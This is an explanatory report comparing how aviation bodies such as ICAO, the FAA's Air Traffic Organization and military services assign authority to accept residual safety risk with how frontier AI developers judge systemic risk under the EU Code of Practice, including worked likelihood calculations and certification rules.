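# Who may accept residual risk in aviation and at AI developers

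## What it means to accept a residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safety measures are in place. Engineers can make a collision between two aircraft less likely or less deadly, but they cannot eliminate the risk. Someone therefore has to decide whether the activity may go ahead anyway, a decision safety specialists call risk acceptance. Aviation organisations have written rules that allow only certain managers to accept a risk and allow no manager to accept one above a certain level. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar decision when they release a model that might, for example, help a user build a weapon, but they make it largely by their own criteria.

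Most of the aviation vocabulary comes from two public bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards for its 193 member States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization (ATO). ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines safety as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". Safety in aviation therefore allows for some remaining risk, and the definition leaves open who decides how much is acceptable.

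### A changed runway procedure

Suppose the ATO wants to shorten queues by letting controllers send taxiing aircraft across busy runways at more places. The case and its numbers are imaginary, but the definitions and thresholds come from the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), the handbook for ATO staff.

The staff first describe the change and the system around it, and a panel then looks for hazards. A hazard is a condition that could cause injury, death or damage. Here it might be an aircraft sitting on a runway where another is about to land, which could happen if a pilot misheard an instruction or a controller lost track of where an aircraft was. The panel also records the conditions in which the system is most exposed to the hazard, such as fog or heavy traffic.

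Severity is the degree of harm that would follow, which the FAA rates in five classes from minimal to catastrophic. If the taxiing aircraft crosses the holding line but everyone has ample time to avoid a collision, the event is minor. A near miss in which only chance prevents the collision is hazardous, and an accident with at least one death is catastrophic. The panel has to rate every credible outcome, because a mild one that happens often can carry more risk than a disaster that almost never happens.

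Likelihood is the expected number of occurrences divided by the number of operations exposed to the hazard. If controllers would use the new procedure ten million times a year across the country, and the panel expects one fatal collision in ten years, the likelihood is one in 100 million uses, or 10⁻⁸. The FAA calls this "extremely remote", a class that runs from one in a billion to one in ten million.

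Risk combines severity and likelihood, and the panel plots it on a matrix with low, medium and high bands. A catastrophic outcome of extremely remote likelihood falls in the high band. This first rating, called the initial risk, counts only protections that are already in use and proven to work.

The FAA forbids a new change whose risk stays high, so the panel has to find further measures. The FAA prefers to design the danger out, then to add safety devices, then warnings, and only then to rely on procedures and training. Suppose the panel chooses red lights that warn pilots off an occupied runway, plus a ban on the procedure in fog, and now expects one fatal collision in 200 years. That is one in two billion crossings, which falls in the lowest likelihood class, "extremely improbable", and reduces the risk to medium. But if a single failure could cause the disaster or disable several protections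 at once, the FAA treats the risk as high however unlikely the disaster is. The FAA's example of the second case is a pair of redundant computers that run the same software and so share its bugs.

The FAA calls the new estimate the predicted residual risk and uses "residual risk" only for a level that monitoring in service has confirmed. A manager has to accept the risk before the change begins, so acceptance is always based on a forecast. The ATO can't check the forecast by counting fatal collisions, because at the predicted rate it might wait two centuries for the first one. The FAA tells its staff to track milder events instead. In the runway case, they might count aircraft that pass a holding line without clearance.

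All of this happens inside a safety management system (SMS), which is an organisation's documented arrangements for finding, rating, reducing, accepting and monitoring safety risks. An SMS also includes the policy that assigns responsibility to particular people, the audits that test whether protections still work, and staff training.

### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Several people sign papers before the runway procedure starts, and their signatures mean different things.

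Risk acceptance is an authorised manager's signed confirmation that he or she understands and accepts the predicted residual risk. The manager is also responsible for the monitoring plan and for ensuring that the safety measures are in place. The FAA gives this authority to the organisations that a change affects, and who signs depends on the size of the risk and how widely the change applies. Nobody outside the FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) can accept a risk on its behalf. For instance, a contractor that runs a control tower may propose a change, but an FAA manager has to accept the risk.

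Document approval is a judgement on the analysis. By signing, the manager confirms that the panel looked for hazards systematically, followed the policy, made reasonable assumptions and prepared a monitoring plan. The FAA states explicitly that this signature does not accept the risk or permit the change. Managers can approve a document because its analysis is sound even when the predicted residual risk is still high, but the change is then not allowed to go ahead.

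A finding of compliance is a regulator's formal conclusion that a product or an organisation meets the applicable published requirements. In the runway case, national authorities will have made such findings about the airliners and the airlines before any of them reached the taxiway. Those requirements already set how much danger is tolerable in, say, a wing or an engine, so the finding settles many questions about risk in advance, but it does not accept the risk of a new taxiing procedure.

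Oversight is the State's continuing work to ensure that organisations comply with safety law, mainly through inspections and audits. National aviation authorities normally do this work, but a separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, oversees American air traffic control. Overseers mostly examine how an organisation works, but this office can also stop a single change. The runway procedure had a high initial risk, so the office must approve the measures that lower it before the ATO may start using the procedure. The ATO and its overseer belong to the same agency, so they are less separate than a private airline and its national regulator.

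### How Annex 19 divides the work

Airlines, airports and manufacturers accept much of their own risk, as AI developers do. Unlike AI developers, they do so within a safety management system (SMS) that the State assesses, and after a regulator has made its finding on the product and the operator.

ICAO sets out this division in Annex 19, the part of its international standards that covers safety management. The current text comes from *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). States must require an SMS from these aviation businesses, which ICAO calls service providers: international commercial airlines, the organisations that maintain their aircraft, aircraft and engine designers and manufacturers, air traffic services, certified airports, and flight schools whose training exposes them to operational risk. Each provider must make its SMS acceptable to the responsible State. For an airline,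 that is the State where it has its principal place of business, and for an aircraft designer, it is the State with jurisdiction over the organisation.

The provider must decide whether a safety risk is tolerable, and it must define which levels of management have the authority to do so. It must also name an accountable executive, a single identifiable person who answers for the SMS and cannot delegate that accountability. ICAO states in a note that it does not intend any provision of the Annex to transfer the provider's responsibilities to the State. So when a State finds an airline's SMS acceptable, it is judging how the airline makes decisions, and the airline remains responsible for making them and answering for them.

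This arrangement depends on how well the State checks providers, and Amendment 2 tightened the requirements for those checks. ICAO's governing Council adopted the amendment on 23 June 2025, and it has applied since 26 November 2026. Until then, ICAO only recommended that States periodically review the safety performance of individual providers. States must now have mechanisms to assess providers' SMSs periodically and to monitor their safety performance. In ICAO's terms, a Recommended Practice has become a Standard. States are expected to try to follow a Recommended Practice, but they must conform to a Standard or formally notify ICAO that they do not.

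Another recommendation became a Standard at the same time. States must now have a surveillance policy that sets out the conditions under which a provider with an SMS may still resolve certain safety issues internally, to the satisfaction of the State authority.

The amendment made the State's duty to examine a provider's system firmer, but it requires less of the State in deciding what level of safety is acceptable. ICAO used to require each State to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system. States found this hard to do, and ICAO replaced it with a duty to set indicators, with targets "where appropriate". ICAO also dropped a recommendation that each State ensure providers' own indicators and targets are acceptable to it.

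It is too early to say how much difference the new duty will make in practice. ICAO does not specify how often "periodically" means, and it expected States to need one to two years to add the strengthened provisions to their national programmes. Some national authorities may not yet be carrying out these assessments, despite the November 2026 date of application.

### The same decision at an AI developer

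Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union's AI Act uses the term systemic risk for the large-scale harm that these models could cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. A developer that signs the Code judges for itself whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable, then justifies that judgement in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such developers.

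Airlines and AI developers both judge their own risks, so a useful comparison has to examine each part of the decision separately. Five questions cover most of the decision, and the runway procedure provides an example of a full answer to each.

- Who decides? The answer should be a post with defined authority. A company or a committee in general is too vague, because nobody in particular then has to answer for the result. In the runway case it is a manager in the service that will live with the change.
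- Who sets the limit? The manager who accepts the runway risk did not draw the matrix and cannot move the line between medium and high. Both come from the ATO's manual, and the ATO needs its overseer's approval to change the manual.
- On what evidence? The FAA wants recorded data where they exist, then modelling, and expert judgement only when the other two are out of reach. It derived its likelihood classes partly from ten years of aviation records. It also warns its staff that a history without accidents does not make the future likelihood zero.
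- Who may refuse? A manager can decline to sign, but the manager may also want the shorter queues. The overseer's approval matters because it comes from an office that does not run the traffic.
- What reopens the decision? A new hazard does, and so does a change to the safety measures or to the predicted residual risk. Each calls for a revised document and fresh signatures. If monitoring shows that the risk is worse than predicted, the manager who accepted it may recall the panel to look for more measures, or may simply accept the worse figure as the new prediction. That second option would let a standard slip a little at a time, were it not for the limit: a risk that has risen into the high band is no longer the manager's to accept.

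## How aviation matches a risk to the manager who may accept it

Under Annex 19, ICAO requires an airline or air traffic service to decide in advance which of its managers may accept a risk, document this authority and communicate it throughout the organisation. In the United States, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations similarly requires airlines and some other aviation companies to identify the levels of management that may decide to accept a safety risk. ICAO and the FAA leave the details to the provider. One airline might have three levels and another five, as long as the State finds the safety management system acceptable.

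Providers usually decide which level of management may accept a risk by the band the risk falls in. ICAO describes three bands in the 2018 edition of its *Safety Management Manual*. If a risk is intolerable, the provider must either act immediately to reduce it or stop the activity. The provider may run a tolerable risk if measures keep it under control, and doing so may need a management decision. An acceptable risk needs no further measures. The FAA's high, medium and low bands follow roughly the same pattern.

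Airlines seldom publish their lists of who may accept which risks. The FAA publishes its own, so its air traffic service, the ATO, is a good example of the full procedure.

### From an estimate to a band

Suppose the ATO wants to space arriving aircraft more closely at airports across the country, with the help of a new display for controllers. The proposal is imaginary, but the thresholds come from the FAA's current manual. A panel concludes that a wrong position on the display could lead to a fatal collision, and it expects two such collisions in 50 million operations. The likelihood is:

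2 ÷ 50,000,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁸, or four in 100 million

The effect is catastrophic and its likelihood is "extremely remote", as in the first rating of the runway procedure. The risk is therefore high, and the ATO may not introduce the change as it stands.

The panel looks for ways to reduce the risk. The likelihood of a collision has to fall more than fortyfold to get below one in a billion. A tenfold reduction would bring it to 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is still in the same class. Suppose the panel adds a separate alarm that warns controllers when two aircraft get too close, and estimates that this makes a collision a hundred times less likely. The likelihood is then 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one collision in 2.5 billion operations. That is "extremely improbable", so the risk is now medium and a manager may accept it.

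The result is sensitive to the estimate. If the alarm actually made collisions only thirty times less likely, the risk would still be high. The FAA therefore asks for quantitative data, not just opinion, to support the analysis of complex changes, such as changes to the minimum distance between aircraft.

The FAA's rule on single and shared failures keeps a risk high, rather than medium, however small its estimated likelihood. For example, the rule applies if the display and the alarm draw power from the same battery, because controllers would lose both at once if the battery failed. The rule also covers a hidden fault that combines with such a failure.

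The reason is that engineers arrive at very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones, which works only if the failures are independent. If two devices fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will be down in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). If they share a battery that fails once in a million hours, they will fail together at least that often, or 10,000 times as often. Under the FAA's rule, the panel in this example has to give the alarm its own power supply and cannot get the change approved by arguing that the battery is very reliable.

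Before doing this arithmetic, the panel has to decide which outcomes to rate, and the FAA's guidance on that is less clear. The FAA calls an effect credible if people could reasonably expect it in the conditions described and within 30 years, the life of a typical air traffic control system. But its table of likelihoods puts the cut-off for credible events at one in 100 trillion operations, which at ten million operations a year would be one event in ten million years. A panel using the 30-year test could therefore leave out a rare disaster that the table would require it to rate. The FAA does require a written rationale for each severity and likelihood rating, which reviewers can challenge.

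### From the band to a post

Two sets of rules determine who may accept the risk. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), also known as Order 8040.4C, took effect in March 2025. Its table of officials covers matters that affect more than one branch of the agency, such as air traffic and airports:

- **High risk:** the head of a branch or staff office, who is an associate or assistant administrator, or the ATO's chief operating officer.
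- **Medium risk:** managers in the affected organisations whose posts give them responsibility and authority for the matter.
- **Low risk:** whoever the branch's own guidance names.

The FAA wants the decision whether to accept a risk made at the lowest level where a manager has both the responsibility and the authority. Its policy does not require any official to accept a risk.

In the December 2022 edition of the manual, the FAA specified in more detail which managers may accept risk for matters within the ATO. The table leaves out purchases of new equipment, which have their own signatories.

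| Reach of the change | Initial risk | Who approves the analysis | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Low or medium | Support managers at the affected facilities | Managers of the affected facilities |
| Local | High | A director, plus the ATO's director of safety policy | Vice president of the affected service |
| National | Low or medium | Group manager of the office proposing the change, plus the director of safety policy | Headquarters directors of the affected services |
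| National | High | Headquarters directors of the affected services, plus the director of safety policy | Vice presidents of the affected services |

A local change normally affects no more than three facilities in one region. A change is national if it applies across the country, alters safety policy, is high-profile, or could affect the FAA politically or financially. A small technical change can therefore go to headquarters if it is politically sensitive.

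In both the order and the 2022 table, the initial risk, before any new measures, determines which official may accept the remaining risk. The closer spacing of arrivals started as a high risk, so a vice president has to accept it even though the panel now predicts a medium one. This makes sense because the medium rating depends on an alarm not yet proven in service, and the risk would still be high if the alarm didn't work.

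But this makes the panel's first rating important. If the panel had rated the initial risk medium, headquarters directors could have accepted it, and one of the grounds for outside review would not have applied. A panel that wants a quick decision has a reason to rate the risk low. The ATO's safety branch provides some protection against this by reviewing analyses before its director of safety policy signs them, and it can later check ratings against what happened in service. A local change with a low or medium initial rating may never reach that director, though, so its rating gets less scrutiny.

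When more than one branch is involved, the same rating can mean different things, so the reader needs to know which scale the panel used. In the ATO's manual, "extremely remote" covers likelihoods from one in a billion to one in ten million. In the agency-wide order, it goes up only to one in 100 million, and the original estimate for the arrivals display would be "remote". On the severity scales, an accident that kills one person without destroying an aircraft is "catastrophic" for the ATO but only "hazardous" under the order, which reserves "catastrophic" for at least three deaths, or the loss of a crewed aircraft with at least one death.

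Under the FAA order, if an analysis rests largely on expert judgement, the panel may not place an effect in the lowest likelihood class, which covers likelihoods below one in ten billion.

### What the signature commits the manager to

According to the FAA, the signature of the manager who accepts the risk covers the predicted figure, the risks the panel identified, the safety measures the ATO will put in place and the targets for checking the prediction. The manager must make sure that staff collect and analyse the monitoring data. If the ATO can't put one of the measures in place, the manager must call the panel back.

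Each measure also needs its own signature, from a manager who can pay for it and make sure it happens. Otherwise a panel could lower the predicted risk by counting an alarm that nobody had agreed to buy. Every measure in the signed analysis must be in place by the time the change begins, even when the risk is medium or low. If managers decide to drop a measure, someone must ask the panel whether the prediction still holds, and the revised document must record any panel member's dissent. The panel may also make optional recommendations, but it can't count them when predicting the risk.

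The FAA allows only one delegation of these signatures, from a director to a deputy director. A vice president therefore can't hand the arrivals decision to a project manager who is under pressure to finish on time. The agency-wide order is more flexible in one area, allowing officials to delegate the acceptance of risk for airworthiness directives, which are the FAA's binding instructions to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already in use.

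Managers may also transfer a risk to someone better placed to control it. For example, a controller can hand a pilot responsibility for staying apart from another aircraft that the pilot can see. The recipient has to accept the risk, and both sides must record the transfer, for instance in a letter of agreement. Transfer alone is never enough for a high risk, because the ATO first has to find measures that bring it down to medium or low.

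### Why other people sign too

In the 2022 table, one group of people approves the analysis and another accepts the risk. The FAA has a separate list of signatories for analyses that are sound but show a change to be too dangerous. These signatories approve the analysis, nobody accepts the risk, and the staff close the project. The ATO then has a reliable record of why it rejected the change, which could save a later team from repeating the work.

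Requiring different people to approve the analysis and accept the risk does not by itself make the approver independent. For a national change with a high initial risk, directors approve the analysis and vice presidents accept the risk, so the approver may work for the person who wants to go ahead. The director of safety policy is a better check because that post is in the ATO's safety branch rather than in the service that would benefit, but the director still works for the ATO.

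The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service provides another, more distant check. It must approve the measures that reduce an initially high risk, as well as any change to the rules on separation between aircraft, whatever the change's initial risk. The arrivals proposal would need the service's approval on both grounds.

The oversight service approves the means of reducing the risk, but the vice president still has to accept the risk that remains. The FAA also uses the word "acceptance" for some of the oversight service's decisions, such as agreeing to measures that involve several branches, but these decisions do not make the service the owner of the risk. If the predicted risk is still high, the change can't go ahead, so the service has nothing to approve.

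Many changes never reach the oversight service, because the ATO can complete the whole process itself if the initial risk is medium or low, the measures stay within the ATO, and the change doesn't alter a protected rule.

### When the forecast turns out to be wrong

Once the new spacing is in use, the vice president has to find out whether the prediction was right. The monitoring plan lists what staff will measure, how often and for how long. The FAA suggests a fairly short period if the main danger is that people are unfamiliar with a procedure, but several years for new separation rules. At each interval, staff update the "current risk", their estimate of the risk based on experience so far. The change becomes a permanent part of the system only after monitoring has confirmed the prediction or shown that the safety targets are met.

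A result may be disappointing because the alarm works less well than the panel hoped, the original estimate was wrong, or the change created a new hazard. The analysis needs new signatures whether the vice president asks for more measures or accepts the worse figure. Minor corrections, such as an updated airport chart, do not need them if the hazards and risks stay the same.

The option of accepting the worse figure gives managers wide latitude. For catastrophic effects, the medium band runs from just under one in a billion down to one in 100 trillion. If a panel predicted one fatal collision in a trillion operations and the true figure proved 900 times higher, the risk would still be medium. A manager could then accept the new figure without adding any safety measures. The new signatures would at least leave a record of the decision and who made it.

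### The limit on new changes, and the exception for existing hazards

The ban on new changes with a high predicted residual risk applies even to the ATO's chief operating officer. The FAA requires the ATO to revise such a change or abandon it.

Revising a change may mean giving up only part of it. In one of the FAA's examples, planners want aircraft to use one runway while others fly over it to or from three other runways. They can make the risk acceptable for only two of the three flight paths, so they allow those two and rule out the third.

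This ban is the ATO's own rule and does not cover the whole FAA. The FAA's agency-wide order requires measures to reduce a high risk but allows the head of a branch to accept it. Under the order, the ATO must still follow its own manual.

The ATO itself makes an exception for hazards that are already in the system. Suppose controllers discover that a procedure they have used for years carries a high risk. The ATO can't simply decline to introduce it, and stopping it suddenly could disrupt traffic and create dangers elsewhere. The manual sets out these steps:

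1. The affected service sends its evidence to the ATO's director of safety policy, whose office checks whether the risk really is high.
2. If it is, the director informs the chief operating officer and the oversight service, and describes temporary measures to reduce the danger.
3. The chief operating officer either accepts those measures and the risk that remains, or stops the operation.
4. Thirty days after the notice, the service must analyse the hazard further and develop a permanent plan to remove it or bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

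The chief operating officer may therefore accept, for a time, a risk that nobody could have accepted in a new proposal. The FAA acknowledges in the order that analysis sometimes uncovers risks that would have failed the test when a product or system first entered service, and that operations may have to continue while engineers develop a remedy. The weak point is the length of that period, because the steps include a deadline for planning the permanent solution but none for having it in place.

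Under the order, a manager who learns of an existing hazard and lets the operation continue has accepted the risk and is responsible for it, even without signing the form. The signature only records the decision. A planned change, however, can't begin until a manager has signed. The distinction is sensible because an existing hazard continues to expose people to danger while the form is unsigned.

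When no one signs to accept a risk, the FAA says that "management officials and/or the FAA" have accepted it. If only the agency as a whole has accepted it, investigators may later struggle to find the person who made the decision. The rule also does little about a hazard that employees have noticed but nobody has properly assessed or reported upwards.

Emergencies are another exception to the usual order. If equipment fails, the ATO may install a temporary fix before the analysis is complete. Within two days, it must send the director of safety policy a memo explaining the change and when the risk assessment will take place. The official who authorised the fix then has 30 days to make sure the full process is carried out.

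As a regulator, the FAA may also face high risks that it can't reduce enough. It may lack the legal power, the technology may not exist, or a new rule may fail a cost-benefit test. It must then record its analysis and its decision, use whatever controls it has, and monitor the danger.

### Named tiers in military aviation

Armed forces also match risks to particular posts, but they do not always set a level of risk that nobody may accept. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), rates risks as high, serious, medium or low. Under the department's acquisition rules at the time, a programme manager could accept a medium or low risk, a programme executive officer could accept a serious one, and only the senior acquisition official of the service could accept a high one.

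These officials buy equipment that other people will operate. They are also responsible for budgets and schedules, so they may be tempted to accept a risk to avoid a delay. The standard therefore includes a user representative, who acts for the people who will operate the equipment. The representative takes part throughout the life of the system and must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The ATO deals with the same conflict by giving the decision to the service that will have to work with the change.

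In British military aviation, commanders decide whether to accept a risk. A Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and a review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) criticised how the Ministry of Defence had managed airworthiness. The ministry then created a chain of "duty holders", each personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. The chain runs from a delivery duty holder, often the commander of an air station, through an operating duty holder to a senior duty holder at the top of the service.

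A British duty holder must be satisfied that a risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would take far more resources than the benefit would justify. A duty holder who cannot meet both conditions must refer the risk to someone more senior. The ATO is less demanding, because it recommends reducing a medium risk further but allows a manager to accept it as it is.

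## What a regulator must find before an aircraft or airline may fly

A manager in the FAA's air traffic service can accept a medium risk by signing for it, but an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval, not just a manager's signature, to put a new airliner into service. The regulator is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. US law divides the regulator's decision among four certificates.

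| Certificate | Who needs it | What the FAA has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The designer | The design meets the applicable safety requirements |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer | The factory's quality system can turn out aircraft that match the approved design |
| Airworthiness certificate | The owner of each aircraft | This particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate |
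| Air carrier certificate | The airline | The company is equipped and able to operate safely |

The type certificate usually takes the most work, and it settles the most questions about risk.

### Agreeing what the design must satisfy

After a manufacturer applies, it and the FAA settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. These are normally the requirements in force on the application date, so they don't change while the engineers work. An application for an airliner is valid for five years. A company that needs longer has to reapply or get an extension, and may then have to meet newer requirements.

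A new version of an existing aircraft receives an amended type certificate. The parts that change generally have to meet current requirements, but the FAA makes exceptions where doing so would be impractical or would add little to safety.

If a design has a novel or unusual feature that the published requirements do not adequately address, the FAA writes special conditions, which are binding requirements for that design alone. They must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. For example, Boeing applied in 2003 for a type certificate for the 787, which was to carry large lithium-ion batteries. The FAA had written its battery rules for older battery types, so in 2007 it added special conditions. One of them required Boeing to design the batteries to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

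Special conditions also fill gaps while the FAA revises its general rules, which can take many years. In May 2010, an advisory group recommended consistent requirements for hidden failures, which nobody notices when they occur. EASA adopted the recommendations in January 2020, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the US rules broadly consistent with EASA's. The FAA acknowledged that, until then, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophic accident. For new kinds of flight controls, it had relied on special conditions and on case-by-case findings that a design was equally safe.

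The FAA and the company also discuss the means of compliance, which are the methods the company will use to show that it meets each requirement, such as calculations, test flights or inspections. The FAA publishes methods it will accept, and a company may propose others. FAA staff record the negotiation of significant questions, and its outcome, in issue papers. In its order on these papers, the FAA (2010) explained that, without a formal process, many problems had emerged only late in a project. By then a company may have built the aircraft and sold many of them, which makes it harder for the regulator to insist on a change.

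### A limit on failures that the company cannot move

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules is an acceptance criterion, written by a regulator, that covers most of the systems on an airliner. The company's engineers identify how systems could fail, alone or together, and rate the effect of each failure on the aircraft and the people in it. The rule requires failures with worse effects to be rarer.

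| Effect | What it means | How rare it must be | Guideline, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury for a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

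The regulation contains the verbal terms, but these numbers come from an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Companies may use other methods to show compliance. "Extremely improbable" means engineers do not expect the failure to happen in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type.

Unlike the ATO's matrix, this rule has no medium band. If a system doesn't meet the requirement, the company must either change it or persuade the FAA to grant an exemption or find that another safeguard is equally effective.

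The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so the total risk can be much larger. Suppose an airliner had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Together they would cause an accident about once every ten million flight hours. A fleet of 3,000 such aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would average about one such accident a year. The FAA states that the numbers are not accident-rate goals. It has kept the values that engineers derived for Concorde because, in its view, aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

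A calculation alone is not normally enough for FAA approval. A company that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of a failure has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The company must also justify its data and assumptions.

A separate requirement, much like the ATO's rule on single and shared failures, is that no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The main exception is a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree it would not happen. A company may not argue for this exception with a probability calculation.

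The 2024 amendment added limits on hidden failures. One of the FAA's worked examples, applied here to imaginary valves, shows why the one-in-a-billion guideline needed them. Suppose a main valve fails once in ten million flight hours. Its backup fails four times in a million hours, but nobody would know until mechanics tested it, which they do every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the chance that the backup has already failed is:

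0.000004 × 1,000 = 0.004, or one in 250

Multiplying this by the main valve's failure rate gives four in ten billion (10⁻⁷ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰), which is within the guideline for a catastrophe. But the design still fails, because the FAA does not allow the chance of the hidden failure in such a pair to exceed one in 1,000. Otherwise, too many aircraft could be flying with only one working part to prevent a catastrophe. Testing the backup every 250 hours would bring the chance down to the limit. The company would also have to show that it could not practically add more protection.

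Some dangers do not suit this kind of calculation. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA can't define realistic probabilities for some escape equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Engineers may also be unable to test every state that a system with complex software could enter. They can then rely on a controlled development process, which must be more rigorous when a malfunction would do more harm.

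The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, a company may assume that the crew will respond correctly. The company should check this assumption with pilots and human factors specialists, and sometimes in a simulator. The assumption can decide the outcome of the assessment, because a failure that pilots can easily handle gets a milder rating and is therefore allowed to happen more often.

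### From test flights to a finding

The company does most of the testing and analysis. FAA pilots and engineers begin the official flight tests once the agency issues a Type Inspection Authorization. The FAA may give this permission in stages, as it did for the 737 MAX 10, according to Air Data News' *FAA clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 to begin next phase*. A new airliner must also fly for at least 150 hours to show it is reliable, or 300 hours if no certified aircraft has used its type of turbine engine.

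The company then certifies in writing that it has complied. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the applicable requirements and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. The FAA can therefore refuse a design because of a danger that the written requirements do not cover.

The finding assumes that the factory will build the aircraft to the approved design and that airlines will fly and maintain it by the approved procedures. As under Annex 19, the manufacturer and the airline remain responsible for safety, although the FAA may check their assessments by making an independent one. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), which said that manufacturers and operators have the duty to ensure that aircraft comply and that the FAA polices them. The Court ruled that people could not sue the government over the way the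 FAA had chosen to spot-check designs. A designer also has duties after certification. For example, it must report certain dangerous failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they have happened.

In 2019, the FAA told Congress that certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and certifying a new version of an existing one takes three to five. The 787 took more than eight years. The 737 MAX 7 took unusually long for a new version. Its review began in 2018 and included more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground tests, according to Mexico Business News' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight*. The FAA (2026) announced its approval on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, and its approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole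 MAX fleet, according to Ryan's (2026) *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

### When company employees make the findings

The FAA has too few people to examine every drawing, calculation and test. US law therefore lets it delegate to qualified private persons the power to examine, test and even issue certificates. The FAA may withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate.

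Large manufacturers can hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit of their employees act on the FAA's behalf. Members of the unit may witness tests and find that particular parts of a design comply. The FAA still decides on the certification basis, special conditions and exemptions, and it issues the type certificate itself.

In 2019, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office overseeing it had fewer than 50 staff. The members often know the aircraft better than an outsider could, but Boeing pays them, and their colleagues have deadlines to meet. The FAA had nevertheless been planning to do less of the checking itself. A 2017 certification guide by the FAA and industry groups describes a transition to "progressively less direct involvement" by the agency in companies' compliance work.

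Congress changed course in December 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act made these changes, among others:

- The FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. A feature is critical if its failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Routine tasks are exempt.
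- The FAA must approve each new member whom a company selects for its unit, and it must assign its own specialists to advise the members who make findings.
- Supervisors at airliner manufacturers face civil penalties if they interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA.
- Applicants must disclose safety-critical information about a new airliner, including details of systems that can control the aircraft without the pilot's input.

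The law still lets the FAA delegate even a critical finding to the company's unit once the FAA has validated the assumptions about pilots. The protection also depends on someone recognising that a feature is critical, and the company's own engineers normally make the first judgement of how serious a failure would be.

EASA has no direct equivalent of the ODA unit. It approves the design company as an organisation. The company's own independent checkers review the evidence, and the company then declares that it has shown compliance. EASA decides how much to verify itself based on how novel and complex an item is, how serious an error would be, and how well the company has performed. Company employees do not act in EASA's name, but EASA still accepts much of their work without repeating it. EASA also validates American designs for use in Europe, so a second regulator can question the FAA's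 findings.

Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and recent decisions about Boeing's delegated powers have concerned who issues it. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing kept its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for other work, and the FAA renewed it for three years in May 2025. That September, the FAA (2025) announced a trial in which it and Boeing would issue certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks.

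Over eight months, the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in the weeks when it issued airworthiness certificates and the weeks when Boeing did. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been allowed to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The comparison was useful, but Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and had good reason to be careful while their authority was at stake. Now that the trial is over, the FAA will have to rely on its continuing inspections and audits to notice if standards slip.

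### The airline's own certificate

Even with a certified aircraft, an airline needs its own certificate before it may carry passengers. ICAO calls this an air operator certificate, and the United States calls it an air carrier certificate. By law, the FAA issues one when it finds, after an investigation, that the applicant is properly equipped and able to operate safely. In Europe, national authorities normally make this decision.

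FAA inspectors review the applicant's manuals, training and maintenance arrangements, then watch its staff put them into practice. A large US airline must fill certain posts with qualified people, including directors of safety, operations and maintenance. It also normally has to complete at least 50 hours of proving flights, without paying passengers, with each type of aircraft for each kind of operation it plans. The minimum is 100 hours if the type is new to airline service.

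The FAA also issues operations specifications, which list the aircraft the airline may use, where it may fly and the kinds of flights it may operate. The FAA can therefore approve part of what an airline wants and refuse the rest. An airline that later wants to fly to a new region or land in worse weather may need further permission.

Certificate holders must also run a safety management system. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended this requirement from the larger airlines to commuter and charter operators, air tour companies and certain manufacturers.

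### What the regulator can do after approval

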